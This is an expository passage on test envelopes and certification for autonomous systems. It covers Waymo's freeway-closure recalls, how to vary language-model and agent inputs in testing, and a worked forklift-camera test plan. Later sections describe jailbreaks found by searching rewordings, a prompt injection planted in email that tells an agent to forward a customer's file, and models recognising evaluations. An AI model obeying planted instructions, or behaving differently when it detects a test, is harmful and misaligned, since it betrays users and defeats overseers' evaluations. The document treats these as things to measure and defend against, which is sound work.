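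Developers who follow UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, write a *safety case*. This is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with the supporting evidence and assumptions. For freeway closures, the main claim might be that the car stays out of closed lanes. The developer would then have to support narrower claims, for example that the car recognises closures marked only by cones, and that it doesn't enter a closed lane to avoid a lesser hazard.

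In the safety case, the developer must also explain how it knows that the ODD is adequate and what the car does when it leaves the ODD. UL 4600 lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, so they are less likely to forget one. But it sets no pass criteria and requires no particular road tests, so it leaves even more unspecified than MIL-STD-810 does.

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) explain that the operational design domain (ODD) is a weak point in safety arguments because researchers have not settled how much detail it needs, and a cautious level of detail would require an impractical number of tests. For a driverless regional train, Schnitzer and colleagues narrow a broad concern such as "lack of robustness" to a specific condition, such as fog or heavy rain, and then set a requirement that the train either meets or fails.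 The requirements for a vehicle that stays inside a factory could omit both conditions, much as engineers tailor a radio's test plan to where it will be used.

Under UL 4600, developers also choose *safety performance indicators*, measurements taken in service that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. For closures, a good indicator would be how many times the cars wrongly enter per thousand closures they encounter.

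### Waymo's crash record

Waymo claims that its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their driverless miles (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In its published comparisons, Waymo divides the number of crashes with a reported injury by miles driven. For the human rate, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the same areas, adds an allowance for crashes not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the places where its own cars drive most.

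Over enough miles, an 82% reduction in injury crashes is very unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose, with invented round figures, that human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles. Over 100 million miles they would have 400, and an 82% reduction would leave 72. Other explanations are harder to exclude. The comparison matches locations but not weather, and Waymo can keep its cars off flooded roads that people still use. The mileage also combines many versions of the software, so the result does not describe any one version. Waymo did not open freeways to the public until November 2025, so most of the miles come from city streets.

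Even a perfect comparison of averages would reveal little about how the cars handle closed lanes. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves a lane closure, and the cars have 40 injury crashes per million miles on those miles, ten times the human average. Over the same 100 million miles, the 10,000 miles with closures would add less than one crash to the 72, and the overall reduction would still round to 82%. A car that entered a closed lane without hurting anyone would not affect the figure.

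### Freeway closures in 2026

The spring and summer entries below come from Waymo's recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn incidents come from a later filing, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date | Event |
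|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 June | Waymo begins installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
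| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |

The last three were probably the cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, although Potter dates that event to 5 November. Another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson said the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures for similar ones in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo described them as "largely isolated incidents", but by 17 November it had paused freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered these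 rides in five of its 13 operating areas. Its cars kept running on city streets, and it continued freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month it had no permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem, so the cars stayed off freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn incidents, so a count of injury crashes would include none of them.

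The filings do not show whether the June software helped. Waymo listed 13 entries over 38 days in the spring and 11 incidents over 40 days in the autumn, but the fleet had grown, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. A fair comparison would also need the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

### Missing conditions and wrong responses

An envelope may have a *missing axis*, a condition that affects performance but nobody thought to list. Closed lanes are not a clear example, because ISO 34503 includes roadworks and any freeway driver expects them. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. Waymo attributed the Bay Area incidents to two causes, failing to recognise the construction zone and giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Where the second cause applied, a car may have detected every cone and still chosen the closed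 lane.

An incident in April is a clearer example of a car recognising a condition but responding wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but kept going.

Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

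The second November recall is closer to an example of a missing axis. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and was then in a collision. A developer could list "officer directing traffic" as a test condition and run it hundreds of times without ever blocking the car's view of the officer partway through a signal. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

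A list can also include every condition separately but omit a combination of them. In January, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. Waymo reported minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Investigation* (2026). The crash shows why testing school zones, parked cars and pedestrians separately is not enough. It does not by itself show that the ODD was incomplete, since a careful human driver might also have hit the child.

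These failures require different tests. The car had already detected the water, so testers would have needed to check what it did next. More pictures of flooded roads would not have helped.

### Monitoring and unfamiliar inputs

Waymo can monitor some conditions without relying on a car's cameras. After the flood, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads likely to flood. After the spring incidents, it improved how it identified planned roadworks. According to Sierra Daily News, California's rules also let local emergency officials send manufacturers a temporary no-entry zone, which cars already inside must leave. But a map will not show a lane that a crew closed five minutes ago without notifying anyone.

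Another approach is to have the software detect unfamiliar inputs. Lohn describes methods that compare a new input with the training data, examine the model's internal calculations, or measure its confidence in its answer. If a model gives "lorry" a probability of 40% and "bridge" 35%, its confidence is low, and the car could treat the scene with caution.

Closed lanes may not trigger such a detector, because asphalt and cones are both familiar. False alarms are another problem, because a car that stopped on the freeway at every alarm would be dangerous. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and only 1% of ordinary ones, and one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million scenes, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so about 99% of its alarms will be false.

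### Fallback manoeuvres

J3016 defines a *minimal risk condition* as the stable, stopped state that a car should reach when it can't safely continue. On a city street, the car can often pull over at the kerb, and it can stop before a flooded stretch of road. But inside a freeway closure, it may have workers ahead and fast traffic on the other side of the cones, so neither stopping nor leaving is clearly safe.

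Waymo's June software made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and the company made more help available from remote staff. Slowing down protects workers in a real construction zone, but a false detection leaves a slow car in an open freeway lane.

Lohn objects that detecting unfamiliar inputs has limited value without a safe fallback. A driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver, but a car without a steering wheel can't hand it to a sleeping passenger. The car has to swerve or stay on course, however unfamiliar the scene. It could rely less on its cameras and more on radar or laser sensors, but it would depend on fewer components. Lohn therefore wants certifiers to measure both how well a system performs on unfamiliar inputs and whether it can detect them.

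The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, shows how much the loss of a driver matters. It grades a possible failure by its severity, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily someone can control the result. A failure that could kill people in a common situation requires level B if a driver can easily control it and level D, the strictest, if control is difficult or impossible. Lohn puts level B at roughly one failure in 10 million hours and level D at roughly one in 100 million.

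Under the same scheme, making the situation rare enough lowers the requirement from D to B again. Waymo did something similar when it kept its cars away from likely floods and off freeways. An operator that owns the whole fleet can therefore have a safe fallback even when an individual car does not. This only partly answers Lohn's objection, because the operator has to know which condition to avoid, and Waymo imposed these restrictions after its cars had failed. Withdrawing cars also reduces the service, so a certificate would need a limit on how often the operator may do it, like the limit on refusals in retinal screening.

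### Updating the envelope from field data

Under MIL-STD-810, engineers should update the life cycle environmental profile as they learn more about conditions in service. If soldiers' radios started to fail behind the windscreens of a new vehicle, for example, engineers would measure the temperature there, add it to the profile and test the radio again at that temperature.

Waymo also used field data to update its envelope, but it narrowed the envelope instead of extending it. On the day of the flood, it excluded more roads and weather conditions from its approved scope of operation. Waymo could restrict its service to what its cars could do, but an army can't easily tell its soldiers to stop using their radios on hot afternoons, so its engineers have to extend the test to cover those conditions.

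Before the cars return to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, Potter reports. An environmental engineer would use the incidents to list the conditions that construction zones present: closed ramps and closed lanes, signs and cones, and closures with another hazard nearby. Each condition would need its own tests, because software that recognises a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix may still miss a row of cones in California.

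"Reliably" would also have to be defined numerically. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 would take 2,995 randomly chosen closures with no wrongful entries, by the same reasoning as for the 299 inputs in the first section. If Waymo changed the driving software during the test, it would have to start again or show that the change could not affect how the cars handle closures.

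## Language models and agents: inputs without physical scales

Engineers can rebuild a freeway closure on a test track, with the same signs and the same gaps between the cones. Test conditions are harder to specify for a *language model*, which generates text in reply to text, or for an *agent*, which lets a language model use tools to do things like search the web, edit a file or issue a refund. An agent works in a loop in which the model picks an action, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the text from which the model picks its next action.

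Temperature is a convenient axis because testers can measure it, rank it from mild to severe and hold it fixed. The same three criteria apply to the conditions that a text system's envelope might limit.

| Candidate axis | Can testers measure it? | Can they order it from mild to severe? | Can anyone hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the request | Yes, if they define the permitted formats | No | Yes, where the developer supplies it |
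| Wording | No agreed scale | No | In a test, but not in service |
| Language | By name only | No | Yes, with a filter |
| Domain | By name, with blurred borders | No | Only if the product has a narrow job |
| Length of context | Yes | Yes, though the contents matter too | Yes, with a limit |
| Tool failures | Yes, by type and rate | By rate, but not by type | In a test, and partly in service |
| Task length | Roughly, in hours of human work | Yes, but tasks of equal length differ in difficulty | Roughly |

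### Format and wording

The format of a request is its layout, including labels, line breaks and capital letters. One prompt might label its two parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", and another might use "PASSAGE" and "ANSWER" on separate lines. A person would treat the two alike. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates such variants without changing their meaning. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks and recorded the *spread*, which is the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

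The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, but Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points on one task. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and extra training in following instructions. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI offered only as an online service, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 across 320 formats.

Testers could not rank formats by severity, as they can chamber temperatures, because formats that suited one model often did badly with another. Changing the format could even reverse a comparison between models. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led the other by at least two points, a different format put the trailing model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time.

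Those models are long out of date, and format is also the easiest of these axes to control. A developer can write one template, test the product with it and prevent users from changing it. A fixed template is like the bracket that holds a radio during a vibration test, and the test report should describe the template. It should also describe the *scaffolding*, the software that surrounds the model and feeds it text, because OpenAI warned that GPT-5 could be sensitive to scaffolding when helping with scientific research. But an agent also reads web pages and spreadsheets that other people format.

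Users choose how to word their requests, and nobody has a good scale for differences in wording. "Cancel my order unless it has shipped" and "Cancel my order if it has shipped" differ by one word and ask for opposite things. "I've changed my mind about the kettle, but leave it if it's already on its way" shares few words with the first request and asks for the same thing. A scale that counted changed words would place the first request closer to its opposite than to its paraphrase.

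Testers therefore have to check that each rewording leaves the correct answer unchanged, or they will mistake a changed task for a weak model. *AgentPerturb* (2026) does this by keeping an altered task only if its goal is the same and an agent can still carry it out. It sorts alterations by what they change and how, then applies them to two existing sets of tasks. One contains work from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and the other involves realistic software applications.

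Rewording still causes trouble for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested agents on altered tasks from two benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent acts as a customer-service worker with a fixed set of tools, while GAIA asks general questions that may require searching the web and reading files. Sensitivity to rewording varied widely between model families and between the two benchmarks, so a buyer could not assume that a good result for one model, or on one benchmark, would hold for another.

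A misread instruction can also do more damage in an agent than in a system that answers single questions. If an agent takes "the March invoice" to mean the one paid in March instead of the one dated March, it may file, pay and report on the wrong document. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that most research on wording has used single questions, and that studies of agents have mainly altered the system around the user's instruction. It tests 29 types of paraphrase on five unmodified language models and on agents trained with four reinforcement-learning algorithms. A certifier can sample from each type, but users may reword requests in ways the list doesn't cover, a weakness it shares with ImageNet-C's list of 15 corruptions.

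A language model can give different results for the same request because it usually picks each word partly at random. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes how the same model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task under identical conditions. A radio put through the same heat test twice would rarely pass once and fail once.

The 299-input test from the first section still works for such a model if testers draw each request at random and run it once. It measures the overall error rate but not how errors are distributed across users. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs. If every request has a 90% chance of success, a customer who sends the same request eight times will get eight successes only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If nine requests in ten always succeed and the tenth always fails, 90% of customers will get eight successes. Testers can tell these agents apart by repeating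 each request and counting how many succeed every time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) evaluates agents on this kind of consistency, robustness to rewording, and tolerance of tool failures.

### Language, domain and length of context

A certifier can list languages and test each one, as with camera models in retinal screening, but good results in Spanish and Italian don't guarantee a good result in Portuguese. A certifier could try to order languages by the amount of training text in each, but developers rarely publish those amounts. Users also mix languages, sometimes within a sentence. Still, software can identify most languages reliably, so a product can reject input in untested languages.

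The boundaries between domains are less clear. A question about the tax on a rented field could count as law, accounting or farming. Performance in one domain is a poor guide to performance in another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a research group that tests AI capabilities, reports that how long a task an agent can complete may differ by a large factor between domains.

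Context length is the input most like temperature, because testers can set it to a number. The *context* is all the text available to the model, including the conversation so far, and its length is measured in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Testers can ask the same question at 1,000 or 100,000 tokens, but the difficulty also depends on the text. Finding an order number in 100,000 tokens of tidy records takes one search, while interpreting a contract of the same length may require noticing that a clause on page 180 cancels one on page 3. A certificate for "up to 100,000 tokens" should therefore state what kind of text the test used.

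### Tool failures

Testers can reproduce tool failures at a chosen rate by placing a program between the agent and its tools. *ReliabilityBench* lists timeouts (a tool doesn't answer in time), rate limits (a tool blocks an agent that sends too many requests), partial answers, and changes in the format of a tool's data.

The rate applies to each use of a tool, not to each task, so the same setting is a much more severe test for an agent that uses tools often. If 1% of uses end in a timeout, an agent that uses tools five times per task will meet at least one timeout in about 5% of its tasks, while one that uses them 50 times per task will meet at least one in about 39%.

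Current agents recover well from simple faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, most models coped with tool errors, timeouts and malformed responses. Their scores clustered near 1.0, the top of the scale, on τ-bench and stayed high on GAIA. But the experiments did not include new tool versions, reorganised databases or changed document layouts.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) cites less encouraging results from AgentNoiseBench, a test with noisy instructions and noisy tools, in which performance fell consistently across a wide range of models. It also describes how one bad result from a tool can cause a chain of wrong decisions. The kind of fault may explain much of the difference. A timeout produces an error message, so the agent has a reason to try again. An out-of-date price looks just like a current one, and an agent that doesn't check it will order the wrong quantity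 and then write a confident report about the order. If that is right, "tool failures" should be split into at least two axes, based on whether the failure signals an error.

Like heat and thin air, these axes can interact. An agent may handle a timeout or a reworded request alone but fail when both occur. *ReliabilityBench* warns against testing its three axes in isolation.

### Task length as a rating

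AI developers increasingly describe an agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. This looks like a proper scale because it has a unit and an order. For the METR paper, researchers collected 170 tasks, had people and agents attempt them, and timed the people. They calculated each agent's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Human working time is a less stable unit than a degree of temperature. METR found that horizons depend heavily on whose work is timed. An engineer who wrote a program may fix a fault in it in ten minutes, while a skilled newcomer needs two hours. An agent that fixes it could then be rated at ten minutes or two hours. As agents improve, people also have to be timed on longer tasks, which is expensive once a task takes weeks. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving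 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

OpenAI has applied task length to its own researchers' work. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finished a task without human help. The figures below come from EconoTimes' report on it, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

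| Task | Period | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | March → October | 23% → 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | March → October | 13% → 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

The gap in success rates between the last two rows could be due to the kind of work, which would make length a poor rating, or to task length alone. EconoTimes gives no task length for either row, so neither should be read as part of the two-to-four-hour band. If most monitoring jobs would take a person a few minutes, 79% would be unremarkable, and 25% would not be surprising if most of the serving code would take a person more than four hours. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to publish success rates for each kind of work within each band.

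Length has another weakness as a rating, which these figures do reveal. A buyer will seldom accept an agent that fails half the time, and so needs to convert a 50% horizon into, say, a 99% one. The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Success then falls as

> success(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

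OpenAI's October figures don't fit this formula. If three and six hours are typical of the two bands, the formula gives a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, at six hours based on the 46% at three, but the reported figure was 35%. The longer tasks may have been of an easier kind, or researchers may have handed over a long task only when they expected it to go well. Either way, nobody can yet convert success rates on tasks of one length into success rates on tasks of another the way engineers convert hours in a hot chamber into days in use.

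The success rates also depend on how OpenAI counted successes. A September report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), explains that an AI classifier judged the outcomes, the human times were estimates, and the success rates excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. In the September data, people had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The method changed before November, so these details may not all apply to the later figures.

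### Inputs that respond to the system

Agents may have improved, or researchers may have learned which tasks to give them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which offers both as possible causes of the rise from 23% to 46%. A desert's temperature doesn't depend on how well a radio works there, but people send more and harder work to an agent that did well last week. They also pick up phrases that seem to help. The distribution of inputs therefore depends on the system under test, so a sample of requests from before the launch will gradually stop representing the requests the agent gets.

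Attackers respond in a more damaging way, by looking for inputs that make the model fail. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. If one in 10,000 random rewordings of a forbidden request works, the model would still pass the 299-input test 97% of the time. It would deserve to pass, because its error rate on random rewordings is only 0.01%. But an attacker whose software tries 50,000 random rewordings has a better than 99% chance of finding one that works. Other people can then copy it, and the error rate on that request in service may rise towards 100% without any change to the model.

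Someone other than the user can attack an agent. An agent that reads email or web pages may encounter text planted to look like an instruction, such as "forward this customer's file to the following address". Tool results are therefore a second route for hostile inputs, and an agent can encounter them while doing the job its owner gave it.

Burglary ratings for safes already measure resistance to human attackers. A safe with the US rating TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of attack by testers with common hand and power tools. A certificate for an agent could likewise state how many people attacked it, for how long, with what software and with what success. It would provide less assurance than a safe's rating, because every burglar has to repeat the work, while a jailbreak can be reused with almost no effort once someone has found it.

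Such a rating would also expire quickly, because results for one version of a model are weak evidence about the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted what both new models refuse after it saw that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a radio in a test chamber, a language model may detect that it is being tested from clues such as an oddly tidy scenario, a made-up company name or a temptation placed too conveniently. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of this *evaluation awareness* in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Other developers' models show it too. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that researchers were testing it.

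When a model detects that it is being tested, its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in service, though detection doesn't prove that it will behave worse there. Being tested is itself a condition that could affect the model's behavior, and every result was collected under that condition. Adding more recognizable tests doesn't help, because 30,000 of them can give a very precise error rate only for recognizable tests. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote test detection into their cars' software, but a language model can acquire it without anyone intending it.

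Certifiers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, with customers' details removed, and real tool results. They can also check a random sample of the agent's ordinary work, as screening programmes recheck some of the patients that software has cleared. A clear difference in error rates between tests and ordinary work would be a warning that the agent may be recognising tests, though it might also mean that the test requests were unrepresentative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", a limit that also applies to environmental tests.

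### A support agent with a narrow envelope

Most of these difficulties shrink when an agent has one small job. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, rewording had a limited effect on τ-bench because the agent had few valid actions. No matter how a customer words a refund request, the agent should follow one of a few sequences, such as looking up the order, checking the date, and then refunding or declining. A general research agent has many more valid ways to respond to a request.

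A returns agent for an online shop, for example, can look up an order, send a return label, issue a refund or pass the customer to a member of staff.

| Axis | Inside the envelope | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Orders and returns at this shop | A separate classifier passes other requests to staff |
| Language | English and German | A language detector |
| Context length | Up to 8,000 tokens | A counter, which hands long conversations to staff |
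| Tools | Four tools, in fixed versions | The shop's own software |
| Tool failures | One failed attempt per request | A counter, which hands the customer to staff after the second |
| Actions | One refund per order, up to €100, to the card that paid | The payment system |
| Wording | Anything a customer might write | Nothing |

Wording still has no scale or limit, but it matters less because of the row above it. Even if an attacker finds a sentence that gets the model to approve an undeserved refund, the payment system will send at most €100, once, to the card that paid for the order. Ordinary software enforces that limit, and engineers can test it by ordinary means. The shop can then estimate its worst-case loss from the number of orders, without knowing how the model responds to language.

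Other rows are less reliable than they look. The topic classifier is a machine-learning model and will make mistakes, particularly with a message that starts with a late parcel and ends with a legal threat. The envelope also needs a limit on handovers to staff, like the one on rejected photographs in retinal screening. If the shop reorganises its order database, it should test the agent again, because *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* did not test that kind of change.

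Limits on actions don't cover what the agent writes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The chatbot had not issued a refund or used any tool. The shop could ask staff to check a sample of the returns agent's replies against its policy, or make the agent quote the policy from a fixed text.

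Narrowing an agent's job helps only those who can accept a narrow product. OpenAI's researchers use agents for work as different as watching training runs and writing code, and a fixed list of four tools would make the agents nearly useless for it. Good results from a constrained agent do not carry over to such uses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* warns that agents may look robust in controlled settings but prove fragile on tasks where the environment leaves many ways to proceed. There could therefore be grounds to certify a model as a returns agent but not as a research assistant, so the certificate would have to name the job, the tools and the limits on actions along with the model.

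## A worked AI test specification and the levels it needs

Like the returns agent, a camera that looks for people near a forklift has one small job, but a single mistake by the camera can kill someone. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European trade union leaders Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine such a mistake. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the emergency brake never engages, but the driver stops just in time. Nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault, because the system kept no record.

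The specification below shows how engineers could apply MIL-STD-810's steps to a forklift's reversing camera. The example warehouse and its figures are invented. The warehouse has 20 forklifts, each with a rear-facing camera. A neural network searches the images for people, and the forklift brakes if the network detects someone in its path.

### Deployment profile and limits

The engineers first need to know how often people and reversing trucks meet, and in what conditions. They count these encounters with radio tags on the staff, because the camera would leave out the people it misses. They also put light meters on the trucks and check a sample of the records against ceiling cameras. They find about 100,000 encounters a year in 80,000 hours of driving.

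The engineers set the limit for light using the 1% rule that MIL-STD-810 uses for heat, but they count encounters instead of hours because a dark aisle with nobody in it is harmless. In the darkest month, 1% of encounters take place in less than 20 lux, roughly the light in a car park at night, so 20 lux becomes the limit. Lenses also mist over when trucks leave the cold store. To measure this, the engineers paint a black-and-white target on each truck's frame, within the camera's view, and check how much of its normal contrast remains. The limit is 40%, again because only 1% of encounters are worse.

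The required detection distance is the combined distance that the truck and a person walking towards it cover before the truck stops. A truck reversing at 8 km/h (2.2 metres per second) travels 1.1 metres in the half second the system takes to respond. If it then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 1.2 metres to stop. Responding and braking take 1.6 seconds in total, in which a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.4 metres. These distances add up to 4.7 metres, so the camera must detect people from at least 5 metres away.

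Clothing and posture have no scale, so the engineers list what they see on site, such as high-visibility vests, dark coats, white cold-store suits, and people standing, bending or kneeling.

Unlike an army, which can accept that a radio will fail in the hottest few hours of the year, the warehouse can't leave a worker unprotected in the darkest 1% of encounters. When the light meter or the painted target shows that conditions are outside the limits, the truck therefore slows to 3 km/h, at which it can stop within 0.6 metres. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes this general design, in which an overseer switches between a high-performing learned component and a simpler one known to be safe. The design requires testers to check the simple component, the overseer and the connections as well. Slow running also needs a limit, as refusals do in retinal screening, and the specification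 sets it at 3% of driving time.

### Tests and pass criteria

The engineers choose eight conditions to test and claim separately. Each encounter in the profile belongs to only one row.

| Condition | Encounters a year | Highest acceptable miss rate | Misses a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright person in full view, good light | 80,000 | 0.1% | 80 |
| Person stepping out from behind racking | 12,000 | 0.1% | 12 |
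| Dim loading dock (20 lux) | 3,500 | 1% | 35 |
| Low sun through the dock doors | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Kneeling or crouching person | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Misted lens (40% contrast) | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Dim dock and misted lens | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Dim dock and person stepping out | 500 | 1% | 5 |

A camera that only just passes would miss 172 people a year, or 0.17% of those it should detect. In most of these cases the driver would see the person.

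The last two rows are combined tests, which the engineers use the site records to choose. Dim light affects 4,500 encounters a year and a misted lens affects 1,000. Both occur together in 500 encounters, compared with about 45 if they were unrelated, because the cold store opens onto the dimmest part of the dock.

The engineers leave out rain and snow because the trucks stay indoors. They also leave out kneeling people seen through a misted lens, a combination that occurs about ten times a year. Even if the camera missed every one, that would add about ten misses to the 172. That may still be too many for the warehouse, which could fit a heated lens instead of paying for another test.

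For most of the testing, the laboratory films volunteers with a camera on a truck and runs the network on the recordings. It tests the brakes separately, using dummies. It runs the dim-light test at 20 lux and adds smaller checks at 50 and 100 lux, in case the network does worse in the middle of the range.

Drivers may switch off a system that keeps stopping for no reason, so the specification also limits needless stops to an average of one per eight-hour shift. At most 83 needless stops in 100 shifts would show with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, provided the stops are independent of each other.

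Finally, testers follow the Department of Defense's advice to search for failures between the planned test points. They spend two weeks trying to make the camera fail, using each result to choose the next attempt. The results can't count towards the miss rate because the testers didn't choose the situations at random. However, each failure could become a new row in the table.

### How many trials

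The figures of 299 trials for a 1% limit and 2,995 for 0.1%, used in earlier sections, come from a general formula. To show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below p, the camera must get through n independent trials without a miss:

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Two conditions at 0.1% and six at 1% take 7,784 trials in all.

However, a good camera would probably fail this test. If its true miss rate in every condition were a tenth of the limit, it would have a 74% chance of getting through one condition without a miss, but only a 9% chance of getting through all eight. Allowing a few misses and running more trials makes the test fairer without weakening the claim.

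| Misses allowed per condition | Trials for a 1% limit | Trials for a 0.1% limit | Total for all eight conditions | Chance that this camera passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 7,784 | 9% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 12,322 | 50% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 16,356 | 81% |

The specification allows two misses. The laboratory has to fix this number before testing, or it could keep adding trials until the camera passes. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A camera with a miss rate exactly at the limit in one condition has about a 5% chance of passing that test. If its maker can repeat the test ten times with new samples and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 40%.

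Makers could also hide failures by leaving conditions off the certificate. If the camera must pass all eight tests, 95% confidence in each is enough, because a camera that is too weak in any one condition has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so of passing overall. But if the maker may list only the conditions the camera passed, a camera that is too weak in all eight has up to a 34% chance of being certified for at least one. To lower that chance to 5%, the laboratory would need 505 trials without a miss for each 1% limit, instead of 299.

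### What counts as an independent trial

All these figures depend on the trials being independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Successive video frames are far from independent. Lohn calculates that a component that processes ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail less than once in 1,000 hours, if every wrong image counts as a failure. The forklift gets several chances to detect each person, and if the frames were independent, a network that misses people in 20% of frames would miss someone in ten frames running only once in 10 million times. But if it can't distinguish a dark coat from the shadow behind it, it will probably miss that coat in all ten. The laboratory therefore counts each walk past the truck as one trial, however many frames it contains.

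Walks by the same person are also related. Survey statisticians have a common correction for this, which divides the number of trials by

> 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of walks per person and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose ρ is 0.3. If 63 volunteers walk past ten times each, their 630 walks are worth only about 170 independent ones. To get the equivalent of 628, the laboratory needs about 2,320 walks by 232 people, or 816 walks by 408 people who walk past twice each. The correction is rough for rare events, but it shows why recruiting more people is better than asking the same people to walk more often. The same volunteers can take part in all eight tests.

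Using one aisle or one truck repeatedly causes the same problem, so the laboratory varies these too. It draws clothing, posture and walking speed at random in the proportions found on site. It also withholds the volunteers' recordings from the developers so that they can't train the network on them.

### Field trial and report

The camera then runs on all 20 trucks for three winter months, with the automatic brake disconnected so drivers don't start to rely on it. The radio tags show when someone was near a truck, and reviewers watch the video of every encounter in which the camera raised no alarm. In about 25,000 encounters, a camera at its limits would miss about 43 people.

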